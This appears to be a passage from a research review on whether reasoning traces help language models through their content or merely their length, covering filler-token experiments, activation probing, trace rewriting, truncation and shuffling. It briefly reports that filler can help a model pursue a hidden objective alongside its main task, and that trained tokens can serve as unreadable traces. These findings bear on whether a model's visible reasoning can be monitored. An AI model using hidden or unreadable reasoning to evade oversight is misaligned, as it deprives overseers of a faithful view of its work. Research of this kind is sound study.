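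The narrow training data is a more serious problem. Training on only two operations, in three of their four possible pairs, does little to teach a model that any operation can follow any other. A model trained on hundreds of operations might combine them more freely. The failure was also easy to repair, since the models quickly learned to handle new pairs when these made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial problems lack the richness of natural language, and that nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can measure how far a test question lies from those models' training data.

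They support their argument with a theorem. If a model's loss on a problem always lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

expected test loss ≤ average training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and Δ measures the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. When a pair of operations never appears in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The loss can't exceed B anyway, so for these tests the theorem allows everything from perfect accuracy to complete failure.

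Other small models have done better on unfamiliar problems. Puduppully and colleagues' arithmetic models became less accurate on problems longer than those in training, but models with correct traces still did far better on them than models without traces. A trace can therefore help even when accuracy falls on unfamiliar problems. To measure how much it helps, researchers need to test a no-trace model on the same problems.

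### How much the student already knew

Student models seem to learn few new facts from distilled traces. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 attempts with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong attempts averaged 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained only on the correct ones, and their gain over the untrained models was 94.7% as large.

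An attempt with a wrong answer may contain only one mistake, so most of these traces probably still had many sound steps about the right problem. The students also learned more than the mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested one student, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the problems it was trained on, for which it had seen only wrong answers. Its accuracy rose from about 13% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct attempts.

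Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned two larger models only on problems that each could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. Accuracy on other problems rose about as much as it did after training on a random set of problems. Learning new answers can't explain much of that gain, because the models could already solve the training problems. Yu and colleagues think that fine-tuned models learn habits, such as breaking a problem down and keeping up a long derivation, and apply them to knowledge they already have.

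Li and colleagues found more signs that the traces make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. Their student improved about as much when they updated fewer than 5% of its parameters as when they updated all of them. Fine-tuned students were about as accurate as the original models would be if a program picked the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of one set of competition problems even with eight attempts, gained little from fine-tuning.

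If so, the best traces for a student may be ones that suit what it already does. Training on short worked solutions from a public collection lowered the score of Li and colleagues' student on a standard mathematics test from 84.8% to 70.4%. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers can teach a student more than human-written solutions, and suggests that this is because they are closer to what the student would write. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on a competition test, against 43.3% for one trained on the 421 with correct answers. But filtering also reduced the amount of data and removed many of the long traces on hard problems.

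Wrong traces did much more harm to a weaker model. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K, making wrong traces by inserting a realistic error and carrying it through the later steps. After training on correct data, the model solved 43.6% of problems in at least one of two attempts. When all the data was corrupted, that fell to an average of 13.8% across sets with wrong traces, wrong answers or both. Accuracy was lowest when correct traces were paired with wrong answers, just as shuffled answers did the most damage in worked examples.

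Reinforcement learning then brought average accuracy back to about 60%, regardless of the fine-tuning data. Without any fine-tuning first, it reached only 35.0%. Fine-tuning on eight tiny examples with wrong sums, such as "655 + 115 = 26", raised accuracy after reinforcement learning to 69.3%, while eight examples with correct sums gave only 60.9%. Wrong sums are unlikely to teach better arithmetic, so much of that difference may be variation between runs.

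Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns the form of reasoning from fine-tuning and the reasoning itself from reinforcement learning. They score only the final answer, so their tests don't establish that the model stopped writing bad traces, though the word "unlearns" in their title suggests it did. On maze problems, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of models trained on swapped traces without making any of their traces valid.

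### What the accuracy figures leave open

If fine-tuning on corrupted traces improves a model's accuracy, the model may already have been able to solve the problems and needed only to write more. It may have learned to put its answer where the scoring program extracts it. Or it may write better intermediate results than those in its training data, and then use them. These explanations can all be true at once, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which mattered most.

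A baseline fine-tuned without traces shows how much of the gain doesn't require them, which can be most of it. This kind of fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0% to 97.9% on bAbI. These puzzles are very simple, so the model had probably been giving answers in the wrong format before fine-tuning. Letting the original model attempt each problem many times gives some idea of what it already knew. Neither test shows whether the fine-tuned model uses the traces it writes. To find that out, researchers have to change the trace after training and see whether the answer changes.

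## Replacing the reasoning with filler in large models

The most drastic way to change a trace is to replace it with filler tokens. In 2023, a large chat model gained nothing from filler. Several recent models do gain from it on some tasks, and researchers have found intermediate results in the models' activations (the internal values a network computes at each position) at the filler tokens.

### How the test works

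The experimenter tells the model to answer immediately, without explanation, and compares two prompts. In the no-trace baseline, "Answer:" comes right after the question. The other prompt puts filler between them, such as a row of dots, the alphabet or a count from 1 to 100. The filler is the same for every problem. Most recent tests also include solved problems in the prompt, each with filler.

The experimenter usually writes the filler into the prompt or the start of the model's reply, so the model cannot write anything useful there. In some tests the model writes the filler itself and may start reasoning in words despite the instructions.

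### No gain without training

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the test on a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They replaced the model's traces with strings of periods, varying the length up to that of the longest of 100 traces for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any set, and on some it fell slightly.

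The most informative set was AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The model scored 28% on it without a trace and 43% with one, and filler produced none of that gain. On the other seven sets, there was little or no gain for filler to reproduce. The trace added less than five points on six of them and lowered the score on HellaSwag, a text-completion test, from 71% to 66%.

Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain why traces help, but the model may never have learned to use the extra positions.

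Pfau and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to use filler dots in place of written reasoning. They trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, the search for three items that add up to zero. With 12 items of three digits each, models without dots scored 66%, close to chance, even though they trained for five times as long. Models with dots scored 100%, as did models with written traces. With only six items, models could learn the task with or without dots.

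Half of the training examples for the models with dots contained dots, and the other half contained traces that listed the sums of pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, with 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. When they used traces in which each step depended on earlier ones, the models did no better with dots than without them in eight of nine runs.

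In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried a more general method. They added a "pause" token to the vocabulary and trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on ordinary web text with pauses inserted at random. The models did not have to predict the pauses. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer.

The larger model beat an ordinary model of the same size on eight of the nine tasks. Its biggest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Goyal and colleagues report the result for the better of the two pause lengths on each task, which slightly favours the pauses. But the pause model was trained on less real text, because the pauses counted towards the same total of 200 billion training tokens.

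The gains depended a good deal on when the model was trained with pauses. When the researchers added pauses only during fine-tuning, the model made smaller gains on about five tasks, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell. When they used pauses in pretraining but not afterwards, the model clearly improved on only two tasks. So most of the benefit came from the pauses before the answer, but the model had to learn to use them early. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a later method that trains special tokens to serve as a trace that people cannot read.

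### Gains in recent models

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that recent large models could do better at mathematics without writing out their reasoning when given filler or repetitions of the problem. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody had trained these models to use filler. He later tested questions that chain several facts together. According to Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

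Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose short problems with a clear intermediate result. For the first task in the table, they kept only facts that the model already knew. Each cell shows accuracy without filler, then with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
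| Two facts added | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chained equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; find 2cad − 29 | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

(Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations.)

The gain was largest on the equations, where the model has to work out that cad is 79 before it can get 129. It was smallest for DeepSeek on sums of two facts. There, a count used as filler turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right. Since the net gain was small, it must also have turned many from right to wrong.

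Neither of these models had gone through reinforcement learning to write long traces. Kimi K2.5 had, and with its trace suppressed, its accuracy also rose with filler, from 31% to 46% on the equations and from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts. It could also write the filler itself, which it did in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when it wrote 25 counting tokens.

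These results don't show that larger or newer models can now use filler on every kind of task. Lanham and colleagues used exam-style questions, and their printed prompt has no solved examples containing filler. The newer tests differ on both points and also use different models. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what leading models can do without traces, pooled results from a range of benchmarks and found practically no effect from any amount of filler. On one benchmark, filler significantly lowered accuracy.

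### How the gain depends on model, task and filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and report gains of up to 13 points. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in code. Most of the models already counted variables so well that the comparison relies on the other two tasks. The table shows results for some of the models, with a count from 1 to 100 as filler.

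| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

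With 1,000 problems in each test, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The larger gains are clear, but they don't appear in every model, or always on both tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven points on multiplication and nothing on nested arithmetic. On nested arithmetic, the models that gained most also had the highest scores without filler, so filler may help only when a model can already solve a fair share of the problems.

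Baherwani and colleagues describe these gains from filler as small compared with those from a written trace on the same problems. This is further evidence against the strong form of the forward-pass-computation hypothesis, under which filler should help nearly as much as written reasoning.

The largest gain in their results, Claude Opus 4.6's 30-point rise on nested arithmetic from 61.7% to 91.7%, is unreliable. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of replies when it was supposed to write filler. The researchers discarded those replies, and the remaining tenth were probably on easier problems. The Opus 4.5 results show how large this distortion can be. When Opus 4.5 wrote its own filler, it reasoned in words in 61% of replies and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the researchers wrote the filler and the word "Answer:" for it, it scored 57.0%. They could not do this with Opus 4.6 because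 its interface does not let users write the start of a reply.

The choice of filler can matter more than its presence. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including prime numbers, fruits, US states and random tokens, and almost all helped Opus 4.5. On multiplication, the kinds that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no solved examples worked best when it had five or ten. Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet helped DeepSeek about equally on their first task, but that it scored about ten points lower when the count or the alphabet was scrambled.

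Some fillers sharply reduced accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems when given ten solved examples and no filler. It solved almost none when the filler was animals, fruits, colours or the NATO alphabet, and its accuracy fell by 79 percentage points when the filler was the word "pause" repeated. In these cases the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the filler interfered with the calculation. Gains call for the same caution, because a filler could raise a model's score by keeping it in the right answer format without helping it calculate.

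Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, without success. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, the model scored about the same on 10,000 problems with filler (73.6%) as without it (73.2%). They also fine-tuned the model on filler outputs from Opus 4.5. It learned to reproduce the filler and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without the filler. If Opus does useful computation while it processes a count from 1 to 100, the count contains no record of that computation for another model to imitate.

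### Repeating the question

Experimenters can also fill the space before the answer by repeating the question. The copies add no new information, but unlike a row of dots, they are about the problem. In *Think Fast*, repeating the question modestly improved the results of GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models, while neutral filler did not improve them. *Think Fast* interprets this as a sign that models answering without a reasoning trace do not generally lack the kind of computation filler could supply, but do benefit from processing the question again.

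A plausible reason is that a model may read the facts in a problem before it reads what to do with them. In a second copy of the problem, every fact comes after the whole question.

One of Pfau and colleagues' tasks isolates this effect. The model has to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero, but every digit in the list has been shifted, and only the last token of the input identifies the shifts, so the model reads the list before it can decode it. The filler repeated the shifted items with dots between them, while the written traces also gave the decoded items. The best of five runs scored 78.7% with nothing before the answer, 93.6% with the repeated list and 95.1% with the full trace. Repeating the list therefore produced about 90% of the improvement that the full trace did, although the models had trained on both kinds of text and the task suited this method.

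### Finding intermediate results above the dots

If dots help because the model works on the problem while processing them, its activations at the dots should contain intermediate results. Pfau and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in a small 3SUM model trained with 184 dots. They froze everything except the last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. The model was 98% accurate with 60% of the dots and less accurate with fewer, so the frozen layers must have stored something useful at many of the positions. On an easier version of the task that needed no dots, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy.

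Brauer and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to look for particular numbers in the activations of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of earlier layers, at any position, to find the tokens that best match them.

To add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), a model has to find both numbers and then their sum, 80. In problems like this, the first number was strongest at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In DeepSeek's wrong answers, both numbers were usually present but the sum was almost always missing, which suggests that the model retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

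The researchers then tested whether someone who didn't know the right values could recover them. They added up each number's scores across the later layers and all filler positions, and checked which numbers scored highest in problems the model had solved. For problems with one fact plus a number, the fact's value was among DeepSeek's top two numbers in 85% of cases. For the equations, the middle value (79 in the example) was in the top two in 82%. For problems with two atomic numbers, both were in the top two in only 35% of DeepSeek's cases, but in 74% of Kimi's.

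Another language model, given the top 50 tokens but not the question, identified both of DeepSeek's atomic numbers 82% of the time. It relied partly on element names in the list, since its success fell to 36% when only the numbers were left. But it was not simply working out the numbers from the names, because its success also fell, to 39%, when the researchers kept the names and replaced the two correct numbers with random ones.

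A result can be present in the activations without influencing the answer. To test for influence, Brauer and colleagues moved stored activations from one problem to another. Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and another asks for Kierkegaard's plus 93, which is 135. After the model processes both, the researchers replace the activations stored at the first question's dots with those from the second question's dots, and leave everything else unchanged. If the dots matter only as extra positions, the swap should not make the model more likely to answer 135 to the first question.

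Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the most likely next tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th and became the model's answer in 6% of cases. Complete switches were unlikely to be common because the model can still read the original question.

In sums of two facts with 50 dots, the logit lens found the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Moving only those 12 produced 93% of the rise from moving all 53, while moving the other 41 had little effect and never switched the answer. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek stores problem-specific results at the dot positions and uses them.

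Brauer and colleagues also compared where each value in the equations appeared with filler and with a written trace. With a trace, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. With filler, the values appeared at successively deeper layers, as they do when the model answers immediately, but they were spread across the dots. This fits the theory that dots add only parallel computation. They caution that this is a visual comparison on one task and doesn't establish that the two methods of calculation differ.

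### Why a gain from filler is hard to interpret

A model can carry out reasoning steps in its activations while it writes only dots. The decoding results show that DeepSeek can retrieve 74 and 6 and add them in this way. A written solution would contain the same steps. A gain from filler therefore shows that the model did not need to write the steps down, but reasoning may still be what makes the intermediate tokens useful.

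It also doesn't show that a model's ordinary traces act as filler. Baherwani and colleagues' comparison with written traces suggests that a model that can store a few results at the positions of filler dots may still depend on written numbers for a longer calculation. They also found that filler can sometimes help a model pursue a hidden objective alongside its main task.

A gain from filler isn't necessarily evidence of hidden reasoning, either. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, and adding a count as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7%. The model couldn't have been working on the problem at those positions, so something else must have caused the gain. The researchers suggest that the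 filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or that the answer's later position in the text may have mattered.

Moving the filler in front of the question is a weaker test of whether the model works on the problem at the filler positions. If it does, filler before the question should help less, because the model has not yet read the problem. Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% on multiplication without filler, 80.7% with repetitions of the word "pause" after the question and 73.4% with them before it. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler placed before the question. But moving the filler also changes the distance between the question and the answer, which could itself affect accuracy. For DeepSeek, the test that moved activations provides more direct evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat that test on Opus, because it requires access to the model's activations.

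## Whether content or length explains the gain from a model's own traces

Tests with filler don't show what a model's ordinary traces do. A more direct test keeps the model and the question fixed and changes the trace the model answers from. If traces help because they are long, extra words should raise accuracy even when they add nothing new, and irrelevant text of the same length should give about the same accuracy as the original trace.

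### Long and short attempts at the same problem

Simply comparing a model's long traces with its short ones is misleading because models write more when a problem is hard. Suppose a model writes about 1,000 tokens on easy problems and solves 90% of them, and writes about 4,000 tokens on hard problems and solves 30%. Long traces will look harmful even if length has no effect on accuracy. The same can happen among attempts at a single problem, since an attempt often runs long because something has gone wrong. In Wang and Reid's samples from Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25.

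To get around this, they had 25 models attempt each question many times. From each model's attempts, they picked pairs of unedited traces that followed the same plan, with one trace at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, read copies of the traces with the numbers hidden and judged whether the plans matched. Because its judgment determined which pairs counted, Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked 6,065 of the pairs, including every pair in which only one attempt was right.

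The table gives the change in accuracy with the longer trace on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 models | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models not trained for reasoning | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

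For the 13 reasoning models in the second row, the extra text made almost no difference. DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned from R1's traces, did gain from it, both here and on GSM8K. Other developers' models built from the same base model and teacher did not gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a quirk of DeepSeek's weights. Models without reasoning training gained on GSM8K (7.9 points for Mistral-7B), but their result on MATH-500 depends on the judge, although Wang and Reid describe their findings as independent of it. That description is true only of the reasoning models.

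A language model then labelled what each longer trace contained beyond its shorter partner, without knowing which attempt was right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when only the longer trace was right than when only the shorter one was. Checking was more common when only the longer trace was right, both in DeepSeek's models and in the other reasoning models. In DeepSeek's models, testing a result by substituting it back into the problem was also more common in these cases. A second labeller and two word counts that used no language model gave results in the same direction.

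So the kind of text seems to matter more than the amount, although this part of the evidence is correlational. The near-zero average could also come from opposite effects cancelling out, if some traces are longer because they contain a useful check and others because the model got stuck while following the same plan. Both traces in a pair are complete attempts, so the comparison shows that more text beyond a complete attempt adds little. It can't show whether the passes used to produce the shorter trace helped as computation.

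### Rewriting one solution at two lengths

In their second experiment, Wang and Reid controlled for content by rewriting traces. Three Qwen models and one OLMo model solved problems from eight benchmarks. Either the model that wrote the trace or Qwen3-32B then rewrote it in a concise and a verbose version. In one example, a man has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what is left, ending with 18. The concise version is 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9, and 9 × 2 with the result hidden. The verbose version explains the same three steps in sentences about the man acquiring and giving away toys.

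The researchers replace every number in the rewrite with a placeholder so the model can't copy the answer from it, but they leave the numbers in the question. The model then has to complete "The answer is".

The comparison is fair only if both versions contain the same steps, so the researchers checked this with two validators. One is a statistical classifier for arithmetic that combines six features of a rewrite, such as its length and whether its steps come in a possible order. The other is the language model that judged the plans in the first experiment, and it can handle all eight benchmarks.

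The gain from verbose rewrites depended on the validator. On GSM8K, it was 2.1 to 6.9 points when the classifier chose which rewrites to count, and −1.9 to +2.7 points when the language model did. The classifier accepts verbose rewrites less often than concise ones. On GSM8K, it accepted 12.9% of Qwen3-32B's verbose rewrites and 28.8% of its concise ones. The few verbose rewrites that pass may be unusually clear, which would exaggerate the gain. The language model accepts verbose rewrites more often than concise ones. When Wang and Reid counted only rewrites that both validators accepted, the typical effect was about half as large, and few of the individual results were still statistically significant.

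They report that verbose text did better under at least one validator in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. This count is lenient because 20 of the combinations had two validators, and so two chances to show a gain. If gains and losses were equally likely and the validators independent, about 21 of the 32 would qualify. Gains were typically 1 to 4 points with the language model as validator. The largest was 27.6 points, for OLMo on a task that involves joining letters from several words. Hiding numbers leaves those letters visible, so OLMo may have been copying parts of the answer.

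A stricter form of number-hiding increased the advantage of verbose text to a median of 3.24 times its original size on four sets of mathematics problems. Wang and Reid take this as evidence that the prose matters, not just the numbers in it. But with the numbers hidden, the two traces no longer match in content. The concise trace becomes a row of blanks joined by plus and minus signs, while the verbose one still describes someone buying toys and giving some away. Wang and Reid call the result a stress test and don't treat it as a measure of the normal effect.

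### Padding a short trace

Wang and Reid tested filler in a separate experiment with the numbers visible, although their abstract mentions it in the same sentence as the hidden numbers. They had Qwen3-32B rewrite correct solutions at several lengths, and they cut each one off before the final step. The shortest version averaged 19 words and a fuller one averaged 139. For filler, they padded the shortest version to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Six models then answered GSM8K problems from these traces.

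| Model | Gain from padding the short trace | Further gain from fuller prose |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Only Mistral gained significantly from the padding, which gave it about a sixth of the benefit of the fuller prose. The padding in these tests accompanies a real trace, whereas the dots in other experiments replace the trace.

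The same experiment offers a simpler argument against length as the explanation. Adding the 19-word trace raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly, depending on the model, so a few words of the right kind can help more than hundreds of extra ones. In another test, cutting a model's own traces from about 300 words to 27 did not detectably lower accuracy on 300 problems.

The models also followed errors in the traces. Replacing one correct step with an incorrect one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, models did 9 to 34 points worse with a corrupted trace than with none. Longer traces didn't always help on StrategyQA either, since Phi-3-mini and Yi-1.5-9B scored about four points lower with the longest traces than with the shortest.

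### Forcing an answer partway through

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured how accuracy changes as a model gets more of its own trace. They had five open models, three Qwen3 and two OpenAI gpt-oss, write full traces for multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, gave the model the question and the part before the cut, and made it choose an option immediately. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions from many subjects).

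The models scored between 31% and 42% on GPQA Diamond with no trace, and between 49% and 73% with the whole trace. To find out what produced the gain, the researchers replaced the trace with other text of the same length. The table shows the effect of full-length text across all five models and both benchmarks.

| Text before the answer | Change from no trace |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
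| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace for another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Neither the length nor the appearance of a reasoning trace explains the gain. Swapping in a trace from another question could seriously hurt performance, perhaps because the trace supports an option label that means something else in the new question.

This result and the maze study's, in which swapped traces raised accuracy, can both be right because the models were trained differently. The maze models had trained on irrelevant traces, while Qwen3 and gpt-oss learned from traces that addressed the question, so they would be expected to rely on a trace's content. Neither result shows what would happen with the other kind of model.

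Accuracy rose most between 60% and 100% of the trace. On GPQA Diamond, however, the models answered 7% to 11% of questions correctly with no trace but incorrectly with the full one. Qwen3-8B lost accuracy over the last tenth of the trace because 27% of its traces contained a formatting command for boxed answers, which pushed it towards option A. A forced answer can therefore reflect small details of layout as well as reasoning. Shorter traces also tended to be more accurate, but Ballon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for question difficulty.

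### When the trace gives away the answer

The figure that seems to favour content most strongly comes from an experiment in which models answered from one another's traces. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven open reasoning models on three sets of questions about ordinary sentences. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In αNLI, they choose which of two explanations better fits what happened.

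They found that the choice of trace explained about 99% of the variance in accuracy, while the choice of model to read it explained almost none. The 99% is a share of the variance, not of the questions or of the gain from using a trace. If every model scored 61% with one set of traces and 69% with another, the source of the trace would explain all the variance, even though the scores differ by only eight points. Although the traces controlled the answers on MNLI, five of the seven models were less accurate after writing their own traces than before.

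The figure also applies only to complete traces. Chen and colleagues divided each trace into ten parts and repeated the calculation after each one.

| Part of the trace provided | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | 4.3% | 32.4% | 41.7% |
| First 80% | 38.3% | 33.2% | 76.2% |
| First 90% | 65.2% | 43.9% | 83.5% |
| All of it | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

On SNLI, more than half of the text's apparent control comes from the last tenth of the trace. The traces usually end by stating a conclusion, which a model can repeat without reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest this explanation and note that they did not test traces without such endings. The conclusion determined only the models' top choice, and how they divided the remaining probability among the other options depended mainly on the model.

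A leaked answer can make any trace look far better than none, and it can also hide differences in quality between traces. When Wang and Reid left the numbers visible, 60% to 80% of their rewrites contained the correct answer. Models given those rewrites scored nearly perfectly, whether the rewrites were concise or verbose. In 29 of 32 comparisons, verbose text had a larger advantage among rewrites that did not contain the answer.

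Not all of the benefit comes from leaked answers, since deleting the sentences that state the answer barely lowered the accuracy of Wang and Wei's models. When the researchers cut traces from the end, a little more each time, accuracy declined smoothly. It would have dropped sharply once the conclusion was gone if the models had depended on it. In another test, they replaced words in the trace that came from the correct option with words from a wrong one. Accuracy fell, but the models chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time, so they weren't just matching words in the trace to words in the options.

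Deleting a trace's explicit conclusions still leaves subtler leaks of the answer. A trace that rules out three of four options practically reveals the answer, even if no sentence states it. Such leakage is hard to separate from useful reasoning, because a good argument is supposed to make its conclusion obvious.

### Useful words in the wrong order

If content matters, we might expect the order of the steps to matter too. Wang and Wei tested this by having one model write a trace and another answer from a scrambled version. They scrambled the traces to different degrees by shuffling sentences, individual words, or blocks of a few consecutive words. The table shows results for one pair of models on MMLU-Pro and on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems without answer options.

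| Text given to the answering model | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Blocks of five words shuffled | 81.3% | 65.7% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Intact trace | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Shuffling the sentences did almost no harm. To measure how much short blocks recover, Wang and Wei compare them with shuffled words and shuffled sentences:

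recovery = (accuracy with blocks − accuracy with shuffled words) / (accuracy with shuffled sentences − accuracy with shuffled words).

On MMLU-Pro, keeping the words in blocks of three recovers (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6), or about 63%, of the loss caused by shuffling them individually.

A made-up medical question shows how this can happen. A patient taking two drugs has low potassium, and the model must say which drug is responsible. The trace contains "Thiazides lower potassium. Spironolactone raises potassium." If all the words are shuffled, the model can tell which facts are relevant but not which drug does what. Shuffling three-word blocks instead keeps both sentences intact. Their order doesn't matter, because the model can use the whole text when it answers.

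The trace in this example works as a set of notes. The notes have to be about this patient to be useful, but the model can use them without following a derivation from start to finish. Wang and Wei also gave models Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of about the same length. These produced almost no gain, so general information on the subject was not enough. The models were more sensitive to shuffling when the researchers scrambled the question instead of the trace, and they needed much longer blocks to recover.

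Word order matters more in mathematics. On MATH-Hard, shuffled words kept 41% of the gain from the intact trace, compared with 57% on MMLU-Pro. For one pair of models from Google's Gemma 4 family, shuffling blocks of three words instead of single words recovered only 30% of the loss, and recovering more than half required blocks of five. The mathematics results may also partly reflect leaked answers, because a shuffled solution can still contain the final number. Wang and Wei report a test with stated answers removed only for the multiple-choice sets.

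These findings apply to a model reading a finished trace. A model writing a trace needs the logical order, because it can't use an intermediate result before working it out. Shuffled sentences already contain those results, so the experiment shows that a model can use a trace without a logical sequence, but not that it could have produced the same facts in any order. Wang and Wei limit their claim to the moment of answering for this reason.

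### Some parts of a trace contribute more than others

Comparisons of whole traces can't show where the useful content is. To locate it, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, cut a trace at many points and let the model continue from each one. They define the potential of a partial trace c on a problem x as

potential(c) = P(the final answer is correct, given x and c),

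and estimate it from 128 continuations. Unlike a forced answer, this measure gives the model time to finish. A part of the trace that raises the potential has brought the model closer to a solution, even if the model couldn't answer yet.

One step can change a problem completely. The researchers' example is the identity

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

Finding the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 takes a long calculation without the identity n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)², which gives the root as 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869.

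They looked for such jumps in correct traces from six models on AIME 2024 problems. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of the traces contained a sharp rise in potential, and 5% to 41% contained a sharp fall. The potential rose steadily in at most 45% of any model's traces. Some rises came where a person would expect them, such as when a model noticed that a problem was symmetrical. Others came at simple arithmetic that the model often got wrong, even though it had reliably done the harder algebra before it.

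In 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces, the potential rose only at the very end. Bachmann and colleagues link most of these late rises to lucky guesses. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long passage that didn't make a right answer any more likely, then correctly answered 80 and described the answer as a guess. Qwen3-32B had no such traces.

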